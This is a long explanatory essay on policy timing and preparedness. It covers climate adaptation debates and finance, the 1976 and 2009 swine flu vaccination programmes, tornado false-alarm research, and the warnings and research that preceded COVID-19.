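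The second reason was that people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, as more of them moved to coasts and to places short of water. Pielke and his colleagues had estimated that worldwide losses from tropical cyclones by 2050 were 22 to 60 times as sensitive to changes in society, such as growing population and wealth, as to changes in climate. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, much of the debate was about whether global warming had played a part, even though scientists had known for decades that such a disaster was inevitable.

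Third, the people who would suffer most were asking for help. In 2002 developing countries put forward the Delhi Declaration, which called for more attention to adaptation in the climate negotiations. Rich-country advocates who kept adaptation off the agenda were therefore overruling the people they wanted to protect.

The first reason is sound, but it has held up less well than the second and third. If emissions cuts take decades to work, countries also need to start them decades early, so the lag is an argument for pursuing adaptation and mitigation at once. Pielke and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the effects of climate change would mount "regardless of even the most effective cuts" until adaptation received as much investment as mitigation. The IPCC's later projections for coral reefs and Arctic sea ice at 1.5 and 2 °C show how much half a degree can matter.

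The taboo was already weakening when they wrote. They noted that the IPCC and the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, had put adaptation back on the agenda. The UN's Adaptation Fund began operating in 2009. In 2011 Klein said that after two decades of storms, floods and droughts, people were adapting "whether we like it or not". Younger activists seem to share little of the taboo. Just under half of the 2,344 people surveyed at climate strikes in 13 cities in September 2019 put mitigation ahead of adaptation, and most of the others gave the two equal weight.

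Pielke welcomed Gore's change of mind but doubted it would be enough. In a letter to The Economist, which he posted in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (2008), he wrote that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as people saw it as a cost of failed mitigation. He predicted that tying its funding to carbon emissions would keep it "a poorly funded niche topic".

### Does learning about adaptation weaken support for emissions cuts?

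For years, advocates feared that discussing adaptation would weaken support for emissions cuts, but nobody had tested this properly. In most of the experiments run since, researchers give some people information about adaptation, give others something else, and ask everyone how much they support emissions cuts.

*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) is one of the first studies of that question. In its first experiment, participants read a news article that presented a new irrigation technology as a way to save water or energy through greater efficiency, to cut emissions, or to protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the other versions, and were more supportive of subsidising the technology. A second experiment did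 not reproduce this result. The adaptation message did not lower support for mitigation in either experiment.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, asked 2,000 Americans whether they supported a higher petrol tax. A control group read an article saying that failing to slow climate change could bring an environmental catastrophe. The other groups read about the costs of coping with climate change, such as higher electricity bills. Support for the tax was slightly higher in these groups, and the difference grew when the article gave a specific cost of $500 a year, as the researchers explained in The Conversation.

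This is less reassuring than it first appears, because Greenhill and colleagues told people that adapting would be expensive, which is a reason to prevent the problem. Advocates feared the opposite message, that adaptation works and the danger is manageable.

Farmers in Norway received something closer to that message. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, randomly assigned 513 vegetable and potato growers to three groups. One group watched a video presenting cover crops, which farmers grow alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil, as a way to cut emissions. Another watched a video presenting the same crops as a way to protect the farm from a changing climate. The third saw no video.

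The adaptation video raised support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions and store more carbon in the soil, while the mitigation video had no significant effect. Byfuglien and colleagues then checked which farmers applied for the government's cover-crop subsidy that autumn and found that neither video had made a difference. Only 369 farmers answered every question, slightly fewer than the 400 the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a small effect reliably.

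Other results are mixed but mostly point the same way. Byfuglien and colleagues describe five experiments in four countries, and in two of them a focus on adaptation made people more favourable to mitigation. In Britain in 2014, 800 people read about either adaptation or mitigation, and the two groups' average support for emissions cuts did not differ. People who had worried little about the climate responded better to the adaptation text, and those who had worried a lot responded better to the mitigation text. Both effects were small compared with the effect of how worried people already were. The British study had no group that read neither text, so it could not show whether either text changed opinions.

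The main contrary evidence is an online experiment in Germany with 2,182 people, from which researchers concluded that emphasising damage close to home may lead people to favour adaptation over mitigation. The experiment concerned which response people put first, and someone can put adaptation first without opposing emissions cuts. The order still matters when both depend on the same budget. The fear may also be better founded for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, since learning about them can reduce support for emissions policies. Unlike a sea wall, carbon removal looks like a substitute for cutting emissions.

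The experiments give little support to the idea that people will stop supporting emissions cuts once they hear about adaptation. The effects they found were small in either direction. Most of the researchers measured stated opinions after a single article or video, so they cannot rule out a slower change over years. They also studied ordinary readers, but advocates also worried that politicians, companies and donors might use adaptation as an excuse.

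### Bill Gates's memo

On 28 October 2025, two weeks before the COP30 climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo titled *Three Tough Truths About Climate*. Gates, who has heavily funded clean energy and health in poor countries, wrote that climate change is a serious problem but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He thought the doomsday outlook was making climate campaigners focus too much on near-term emissions goals and diverting money from better ways to improve lives in a warming world. He asked governments to judge their progress by human welfare more than by temperature, and argued that health and prosperity are the best defence against a changing climate.

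Gates still supported cutting emissions. He wrote that every tenth of a degree of warming avoided is valuable, and called for more investment to make clean technologies as cheap as polluting ones. But he also told reporters that, if he had to choose, he would eradicate malaria rather than prevent a tenth of a degree of warming.

President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had won the war on the climate change "hoax" and that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong. Gates replied that Trump had badly misread the memo. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer had warned that people who wanted to destroy climate policy would exploit Gates's words, however clearly Gates said he took the problem seriously. Michael Mann said Gates had it backwards, because nothing threatens developing countries more than the climate crisis. The economist Jeffrey Sachs saw no reason to choose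 between fighting poverty and fighting climate change, since the world could afford both.

The two sides had the same argument over malaria two decades earlier, in an exchange in *Science* that Pielke described in 2005. Indur Goklany, an American government analyst, calculated that halting all further warming would reduce the number of people at risk of malaria in the 2080s by at most 3.5%. Spending $1.25 billion a year or less on bed nets, insecticides and better care could halve the roughly one million deaths a year much sooner. David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, replied that there was "no real choice" between acting on the climate and acting on poverty and disease.

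Goklany's comparison was strong on malaria, but emissions cuts would also reduce heat deaths, crop losses and floods, so setting their whole cost against one disease makes them look worse than they are. King was right that rich countries could pay for both, but he did not say what to do if they paid for neither in full. Gates wrote while several rich governments were cutting foreign aid, which made the choice harder to dismiss.

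The response to the memo gave the advocates' old fear some support that the experiments could not. Gates argued for attending to human welfare, and Trump presented his argument as a case for ignoring emissions. It is much harder to show that this changed any policy, because Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement in January 2025, nine months before Gates published the memo.

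### What delay costs

The fear also has to be weighed against the cost of neglecting adaptation for so long. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published an estimate that every $1 spent on coastal protection prevents $14 in damage, according to Climate Adaptation Platform's *Adaptation Gap Report Sees Finance Gap in Developing Countries* (2025).

To see what such a ratio implies for timing, suppose a sea wall costs $1 million and would prevent $14 million of damage spread evenly over fifty years, or $280,000 a year. A government that waits ten years to build it keeps its $1 million for a decade, but the town suffers $2.8 million of damage that the wall can't undo later. In reality the damage would come in a few bad storms, so the town might be lucky for ten years or lose everything in the first year.

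The 14-to-1 figure covers only one kind of protection, and governments would presumably build the most valuable walls first, so it should not be applied to adaptation in general. It also does not measure how much harm the taboo did. Poor countries had little money for sea walls before climate advocates took any position on them, and many would have remained unprotected even if every campaigner had supported building them.

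Later spending cannot prevent some losses. UNEP warned in its 2026 report that people, communities and ecosystems reach limits to how far they can cope, after which harm is unavoidable. A separate UN fund now helps countries with losses they could not prevent. In its first round, 119 developing countries asked for a total of $2.8 billion, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). The fund had set aside $342 million.

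### From a taboo to an unpaid bill

Once advocates accepted adaptation, the argument moved to who would pay. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, developed countries promised to double their adaptation finance from its 2019 level to about $40 billion a year by 2025. UNEP reports each year on the gap between what they provide and what developing countries need, and its last two reports differ on whether the promise will be met.

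| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Latest public finance from developed countries | $26 billion (2023) | $28.2 to $31.7 billion (2024) |
| What developing countries will need each year by 2035 | $310 to $365 billion | $305 billion, or $420 billion with inflation |
| Doubling to about $40 billion by 2025 | Missed on current trends | Could still be met |

UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimated that adaptation needs were 12 to 14 times the money available. A year later the ratio was about ten, before adjusting for inflation. UNEP saw some chance of meeting the goal of doubling adaptation finance to $40 billion, because multilateral development banks, which lend to poorer countries on behalf of many governments, had probably increased their adaptation funding substantially in 2025. Total finance would have had to rise by between a quarter and two fifths in a single year to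 reach the goal, and it had risen by only about $1 billion the year before.

The headline figures also make donors look more generous than they are. Loans made up 55% of adaptation finance in 2024, and about half of that lending was on commercial terms, so some of the poorest countries are borrowing to protect themselves from a problem they did little to cause. Much of the money goes to projects only loosely connected to adaptation. UNEP looked at 111 investments by 13 funds and found a strong adaptation rationale in only 15, while resilience was a secondary benefit in 75, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026).

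That last finding is ambiguous. Pielke would say that good adaptation is usually part of ordinary development, such as better drains or a new grain variety, and that requiring projects to have a purely climate rationale repeats the mistake of the 1992 definition. But if almost any project can count as adaptation, donors can meet a target by relabelling what they already fund.

At COP30 in November 2025, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035 but did not agree on the starting figure. Tripling the roughly $28 billion that developed countries provided in 2024 would give about $85 billion a year, while tripling the $40 billion they had promised for 2025 would give $120 billion. These totals match the ends of UNEP's projected range, and the difference between them, about $35 billion a year, is more than developed countries provided in 2024. Even the higher total would cover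 only 29% of the need after inflation. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, said in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) that the world was unprepared for the present climate, let alone for what overshoot would bring.

Governments had a chance to fix the baseline at COP31 in Antalya. The summit ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without the cover decision that usually sets out its main political conclusions. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which did not refer clearly to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries were unhappy that the summit had not agreed on a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation.

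Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) reported in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the EU had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises on finance. They were writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The EU and its allies could answer that omitting fossil fuels from the agreement would leave poor countries with more to adapt to.

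In Antalya, a dispute over mitigation therefore helped to defeat a text on adaptation, the reverse of what advocates had feared in the 1990s. The loss to adaptation was limited, because countries still adopted separate decisions on national adaptation plans, the Adaptation Fund and a global goal on adaptation. The rejected pact would not have settled the baseline either. Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, a Ghanaian minister who spoke for the African negotiators, criticised the draft for leaving it unclear, according to the Mail & Guardian.

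The promise to triple adaptation funding still stands, but it has no agreed starting figure or clear way to track progress. In 2035 a donor could say that $85 billion a year had met the promise, while a recipient could say that it fell $35 billion short.

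## Swine flu in 1976 and 2009: preparing for pandemics that proved mild or never came

Most of the timing errors in climate policy involved doing too little. Public health officials have also been accused of doing too much. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In 2009 governments around the world bought vaccine against one that was mild for most people who caught it. Both episodes hurt the officials who had raised the alarm, but it is less clear whether they also weakened later responses.

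### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that he and three other recruits had caught a swine flu virus.

Joseph Califano, who became US health secretary in 1977, asked two Harvard professors to work out what had gone wrong with the 1976 swine flu program. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), drew on official files and interviews with as many of the participants as they could reach.

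Specialists had several reasons to worry. The recruits had probably caught the virus from one another, not from pigs. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it, because viruses of this type had not circulated widely among people since the 1920s. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. Experts also associated a swine flu virus with the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide, including about 500,000 Americans.

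Many experts also believed that pandemics came in cycles. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that they had arrived every eleven years, a theory based on only three dates (1946, 1957 and 1968), and he urged officials to plan for the next one without delay.

However, investigators found no swine flu outside the camp. By early March they knew of 13 sick men, one of whom had died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been exposed to the virus. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives a lower figure of more than 200. David Sencer was CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme.

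### One decision that should have been two

Sencer put these findings to a committee of outside vaccine advisers on 10 March. Most of them privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2 and 20%, but they did not discuss these numbers at the meeting. Kilbourne, who attended as a guest, thought a pandemic was very likely. The committee agreed that manufacturers should quickly make enough vaccine for everyone. Vaccine makers grew flu virus in fertilised hens' eggs, and if they slaughtered their roosters as usual at the end of the season, they could not resume production for months.

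One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, asked what would make them switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to storing the vaccine. A New York Times reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. Sencer did not pursue the question. His staff had already rejected a stockpile because a vaccine takes two weeks to bring immunity, while flu makes people ill within days and air travellers could carry it across the country. One of two senior colleagues also warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

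The advice then lost most of its uncertainty as it moved up through the government. On 13 March Sencer wrote a memo describing "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and asking for a decision within two weeks on making and giving the vaccine. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it killing a million Americans.

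The advisers had not believed this. They thought antibiotics would hold down deaths even if the virus spread, because bacterial pneumonia had killed many of the victims in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have had separate odds in mind for spread and severity. If both were 2%, the chance of a severe pandemic would be 1 in 2,500. If both were 20%, it would be 1 in 25.

Sencer and Millar later wrote that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff had raised it with the White House. But Sencer gave the 1918 death toll in the second item of his memo's list of facts.

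On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked a group of scientists for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. Alexander was absent because nobody had put him on the list. Ford then announced, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him, that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized Sencer for combining the decision to order vaccine with the decision to use it. The government had to order vaccine within weeks, but it did not have to decide in March whether to vaccinate people. Sencer could have ordered the vaccine and announced a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. More generally, they wanted officials to say at the start what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead.

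Sencer's objection to waiting was serious. Some sceptical state officials later claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak, but flu might have crossed the country sooner. Sencer and Millar note that in 1918 an early outbreak at an army camp came several months before the widespread outbreaks of late summer, so a quiet spring was weak evidence that no pandemic was coming.

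A stockpile would not have saved much money either. Sencer estimated that the programme would cost $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine, so the government could have saved at most about a quarter by waiting. The larger benefit would have been to spare people an injection they did not need and to spare CDC the blame for giving it.

The advisers gave little weight to that benefit. Reuel Stallones, a public health dean on the committee, explained its reasoning with a four-box table like those forecasters use for hits, misses and false alarms. In his table, only a pandemic without a programme caused avoidable harm, so a false alarm counted as harmless.

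### Why officials could not change course

By July there had been no new cases worldwide for months, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability "unknown". He and Sencer had been proud of refusing to estimate the probability, so they had no estimate to lower, and Ford continued the program.

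Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against claims from people the vaccine might harm. Congress agreed in August that the government would handle those claims, shortly after a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days it seemed that they might have died of swine flu, but they had caught what doctors now call Legionnaires' disease.

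Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. Millar explained only then that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after vaccination by chance. Officials had discussed this problem earlier but had not told the public, for fear of putting people off. Weekly vaccinations still rose, from 2.4 million in the week of the scare to 6.4 million in mid-November.

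Later in November doctors in Minnesota began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. Early estimates put their risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times that of unvaccinated people, and their risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. That is about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Sencer and Millar argue that the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. But doctors had found only one case that autumn that they could not trace directly to pigs, and Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December.

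Califano replaced Sencer in February 1977. The news broke while Sencer was presenting to a televised meeting, and many health specialists thought Califano had sacrificed him in public. Neustadt and Fineberg worried more about the agency. They wrote that if CDC correctly foresaw the next disaster, people might dismiss the warning as crying wolf, and some of them could die as a result.

Sencer and Millar defend the programme, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also admit that the decision to vaccinate based on one outbreak deserves serious debate, and that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to stop. Their principle is a good reason for buying vaccine in March, when nobody could tell what the virus would do, but a much weaker one for injecting it in October, after eight months without a second outbreak.

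### The pandemic of 2009

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, also of pig origin, spread from North America to much of the world. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated the true number at roughly 150,000 to 575,000. That is close to the toll of an ordinary flu season, although far more of the dead were young.

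The WHO's pandemic declaration described how widely the virus had spread, but many people took it as a measure of how dangerous the virus was. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, accused the WHO of dropping widespread and severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before a virus appeared that met only the new definition. According to the magazine Inside Story, they blamed rigid planning, not a conspiracy with drug companies.

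The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, went further in June 2010. It accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money, causing unjustified fear and hiding possible conflicts of interest among their advisers.

The WHO asked an outside committee to review its response, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 response. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing or commercial influence, but criticised the WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, lacking a clear measure of severity and keeping its emergency advisers' names secret. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic, a problem that critics of the vaccine purchases had given little attention.

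Sencer's 1976 memo had caused the same confusion between spread and severity. Governments learned more from that episode about vaccine safety. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study of seven European countries, reports that the 1976 cases of the syndrome led to closer monitoring in 2009. It found that the syndrome was about twice as common as usual in the six weeks after vaccination. The absolute risk was small, at 1 to 3 cases per million people vaccinated, compared with 10 per million in 1976, according to *Lighting Strikes Twice*.

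### France's vaccines and masks

The French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009 for about 65 million people, because it expected each person to need two. One dose turned out to be enough for most adults. The government set up special vaccination centres and at first left family doctors out of the campaign. About 6 million people were vaccinated, fewer than one in ten, and in January 2010 France cancelled 50 million doses. Politicians and comedians mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for years.

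France also had a large stockpile of masks. Around 2010 the state held about a billion surgical masks and several hundred million FFP2 masks, which fit more closely and protect the wearer better. When COVID-19 reached France in early 2020, the state had a little over 100 million surgical masks and no FFP2 masks. Both houses of the French parliament held inquiries that year into how the stockpile had shrunk.

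After what happened to Bachelot, officials' fear of being ridiculed for hoarding probably made a large stockpile harder to defend, but other decisions explain much of the fall in France's mask supply. The state stopped replacing FFP2 masks, which expire after a few years. Guidance issued in 2013 made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own staff, which moved the cost off the state's budget. In 2018 tests showed that most of the remaining surgical masks no longer met the required standard. Officials had hundreds of millions destroyed and ordered only about 100 million replacements, because they expected to be able to buy more masks quickly in an emergency. Many of the factories that made them were in China, where COVID-19 began.

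Each of these choices would have saved money even without the false alarm, and officials made the last of them nine years after the pandemic. Critics had also mocked Bachelot mainly for buying too much vaccine, not too many masks. The 2009 episode therefore seems to have contributed to the shortage, but budget policy looks like the larger cause. Still, nobody can say what officials would have done if the 2009 virus had been deadly.

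Opinion of Bachelot improved in March 2020, when people who could not find a mask began to praise her foresight. This was outcome bias in her favour, because the information she had in 2009 had not changed.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Tornado warnings offer a better test of the cry-wolf effect than pandemics do, because there are many of them. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

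Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for other factors such as the tornado's strength and how far in advance people were warned.

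Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. They surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states and matched their answers to warning records for their counties. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false alarms, but respondents guessed 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the local rate. The actual rate did not predict whether people took protective action after a warning. People who guessed a higher rate were slightly more likely to act, with odds about 8% higher for each additional ten percentage points.

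Lim and colleagues asked people what they remembered doing, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were. Their county figures covered only five years and about a dozen warnings per county, so chance affected the measured rates and made a real effect harder to detect. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are harder to misreport, but they could not observe why people died. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways their model did not capture.

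Lim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they too misjudged the local rate. In another, people who believed false alarms were common were less likely to take shelter. Among Lim and colleagues' own respondents, 868 also said they had ignored a warning because past experience suggested they were safe. But 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, and the most common feelings after one were relief and gratitude. Together, these findings suggest that the cry-wolf effect exists in some places but is weaker and less regular than forecasters fear.

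Tornado warnings also differ from pandemic warnings in who has to respond. A family can easily shelter in a bathroom for twenty minutes, but a government has to spend large sums on vaccine, and the politicians who approve the money remember who asked for it last time. When a new strain called Russian flu reached the United States in 1978, Califano asked Congress for $15 million to help states vaccinate people at high risk. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a plan from "the same folks who brought us swine flu", and Congress had still not approved the money when Neustadt and Fineberg finished their study.

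## The warnings before COVID-19 and the first weeks of 2020

In the five years before COVID-19, specialists repeatedly warned governments that a severe pandemic would come and that nobody was ready. Unlike the officials who raised the alarm in 1976 and 2009, they were soon proved right. Governments mostly accepted the warnings but funded only a small part of the preparation needed. When the virus arrived, many lost several weeks waiting for proof that it was as dangerous as it looked.

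### Five years of warnings

Ebola, a virus that kills about half the people it infects, broke out in Guinea and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014. The WHO declared an international emergency in August, more than four months after Guinea announced the outbreak. Over 11,000 people died. In December the US Congress approved $5.4 billion, mostly to fight Ebola itself, and the government set aside about $1 billion to help poorer countries detect and contain epidemics over the next five years. In early 2018, as this one-time money ran out, the CDC planned to cut this work from 49 countries to 10.

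At a conference in Vancouver in spring 2015, Bill Gates said a virus was more likely than a war to kill over 10 million people in the coming decades. He asked governments for stronger health systems in poor countries, a reserve of medical staff who could deploy alongside soldiers, regular exercises, and research on vaccines and tests. The response was partial. In January 2017 Norway, Germany, Japan, Gates's foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, pledged $460 million to CEPI, a new organisation that pays for vaccines against diseases that drug companies have little commercial reason to work on.

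In October 2016 more than 900 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation set seven weeks into a flu pandemic that could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers reported to the health department that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. They listed 22 lessons, several about care services that could not absorb extra patients. Officials drafted emergency legislation, which ministers later used for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. But the government then moved many planners to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and by June 2020 it had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons. The government did not release the report until October 2020, five months after the Guardian published a leaked copy.

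Cygnus also prepared officials for the wrong disease, flu. British planners had assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so they focused more on treating the sick than on tracing and isolating people who might infect others. Earlier in 2016, officials had run a smaller exercise on MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and participants had asked for better quarantine and contact-tracing plans. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

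The US health department ran its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists brought a new flu strain home from China and 586,000 Americans died. Participants disagreed about who was in charge, and states gave conflicting instructions on closing schools. In a draft report that October, staff concluded that the department lacked the money and clear legal authority to lead a response. They marked the draft not for release, and COVID-19 arrived before anyone had acted on it.

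The exercise had also shown that masks would run short. The federal emergency stockpile held 35 million N95 masks, which filter fine particles, and many of them were old. The country needed 3.5 billion, according to Dinerstein's *We Were Warned. We Still Failed*. Like France's mask stockpile, the American one had shrunk after 2009, because officials handed out tens of millions of N95 masks during the swine flu pandemic and did not fully replace them.

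In October 2019 two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average score was 40 out of 100, and the organisations urged governments to fund the missing capacity and the UN to hold a summit of national leaders. Nobody had a duty to act on the scores, and some politicians drew comfort from them. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and on 26 February 2020 President Donald Trump held up the ranking at a press conference. Both countries later had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. The index mostly measured governments' capacity, which turned out to be a poor guide to how they would respond.

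The last warning came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which the WHO and the World Bank had set up in 2018 because of the Ebola epidemic. In September 2019 the board said that the world was not prepared for a pandemic and needed to work harder at detecting and controlling outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*. In its report, *A World at Risk*, the board asked heads of government to commit money and to appoint a senior official in each country to coordinate preparations, and it set targets for September 2020. The board still assesses the world's readiness, most recently in 2026.

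The GPMB report and the index came out only a few months before the outbreak, too late for any government to rebuild a stockpile or train staff. The warnings of 2015 and 2016 are a fairer test of whether governments act on warnings. Officials had more than three years to act on Cygnus and finished about a third of the work.

### The White House pandemic office

One American dispute about preparedness concerns a small office in the National Security Council, the White House staff who coordinate security policy. President Barack Obama's administration created the office, a directorate for global health security and biodefence, after the Ebola epidemic. In May 2018 Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, merged it with two directorates that dealt with arms control and with terrorists' use of weapons of mass destruction. The health directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left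 that month, and Bolton did not appoint anyone else to the post.

Beth Cameron, who had run the office under Obama, wrote in March 2020 that Trump had closed it. She argued that the government needed a senior White House official whose only job was to watch for epidemics and press the rest of the government to respond. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate from 2018 to 2019, replied that nobody had dissolved the office. He said that the council's staff had grown too large, that the three directorates had overlapped, and that the experts on biological threats had stayed and were stronger together. The administration had also published a national biodefence strategy in September 2018.

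They agree on most of the facts. The government kept much of the expertise but lost a dedicated unit and its leader. By most accounts, staff at the council did raise the alarm about the new virus in January 2020, so the reorganisation probably doesn't explain why the president was slow to act the next month. It is harder to say what a senior official with no other duties might have achieved in the twenty months before January, for example by pressing for more masks. But the government had not refilled the stockpile even when the office was in place.

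### Why governments neglected to prepare

Preparing for disasters does little for a politician's chances of re-election. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on American natural disasters, federal spending and election results. They compared how the president's party did where the government had spent more on disaster relief with how it did where the government had spent more on preparedness.

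Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness. In presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, doubling relief payments before an election raised the incumbent party's vote share by about half a percentage point on average. From the damage in later disasters, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

Suppose a president has $10 million to spend on a county that often floods. If she spends it on stronger levees and drains, the county avoids about $150 million of damage, but over many years and mostly under other presidents, and few residents will notice the floods that were prevented. If she spends it on relief cheques after a flood, residents will know who helped them and may vote for her.

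The $15 is an average over all the places and years in the data, so it already allows for money spent where no disaster came. It depends on a statistical comparison between counties, which may differ in ways that spending records do not capture, and it comes mainly from events such as storms and floods. It can't be applied directly to pandemics, which are much rarer and do not strike one county at a time. The finding that voters gave no electoral credit for preparedness probably transfers better, since a full mask stockpile is even less visible than a levee. That finding doesn't mean that voters oppose preparedness.

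Dinerstein summarises further reasons for neglect listed by the economist Alex Tabarrok. A leader who acts early faces immediate and obvious consequences, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is hard to trace to one person. If early action works, people conclude that there was never much of a threat, and the leader looks like an alarmist.

The intelligence scholar Erik Dahl gives a different explanation in Just Security, a US law and security policy website. He distinguishes strategic warnings that a kind of disaster is likely some day from tactical warnings about a specific threat as it appears. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, warned of a worldwide pandemic, along with cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, competition between great powers and environmental change. Dahl asks where a policymaker who wanted to act on such a list would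 have started.

The participants in Cygnus identified specific weaknesses and listed 22 lessons, but the government left most of the work unfinished, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Incentives explain the unfinished work better. Dahl's argument applies more to general statements such as the GPMB's. It is also a useful check on hindsight, because in 2020 people looked for past pandemic warnings and paid little attention to the warnings on the same lists that had not come true.

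Tabarrok proposes relying less on brave politicians by creating a trust fund that releases money automatically when health indicators cross a threshold, and by routinely testing sewage, which can reveal an outbreak before people seek treatment. An automatic trigger still has to be set well. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money to poor countries during a pandemic, but not until at least 12 weeks after an outbreak began. The bonds paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, after the virus had reached almost every country.

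### Research that was ready in time

Some early work did help. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and within two days American researchers had designed a vaccine against it. They could do this because other scientists had spent years studying which part of a coronavirus to target and how to get the body to recognise it.

Research on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, and on MERS, first identified in 2012, had shown that a vaccine should target the spike protein, which these viruses use to enter human cells. The spike changes shape easily, and the immune system responds best to the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. By 2017 scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities had found two small changes that held the MERS spike in that shape. In 2020 they made the same two changes to the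 spike of the COVID-19 virus.

The other half was messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A vaccine can use it to make the body's cells produce the spike. Injected messenger RNA caused severe inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found that altering one of its chemical building blocks largely prevented this. In 2013 the US Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop the technology.

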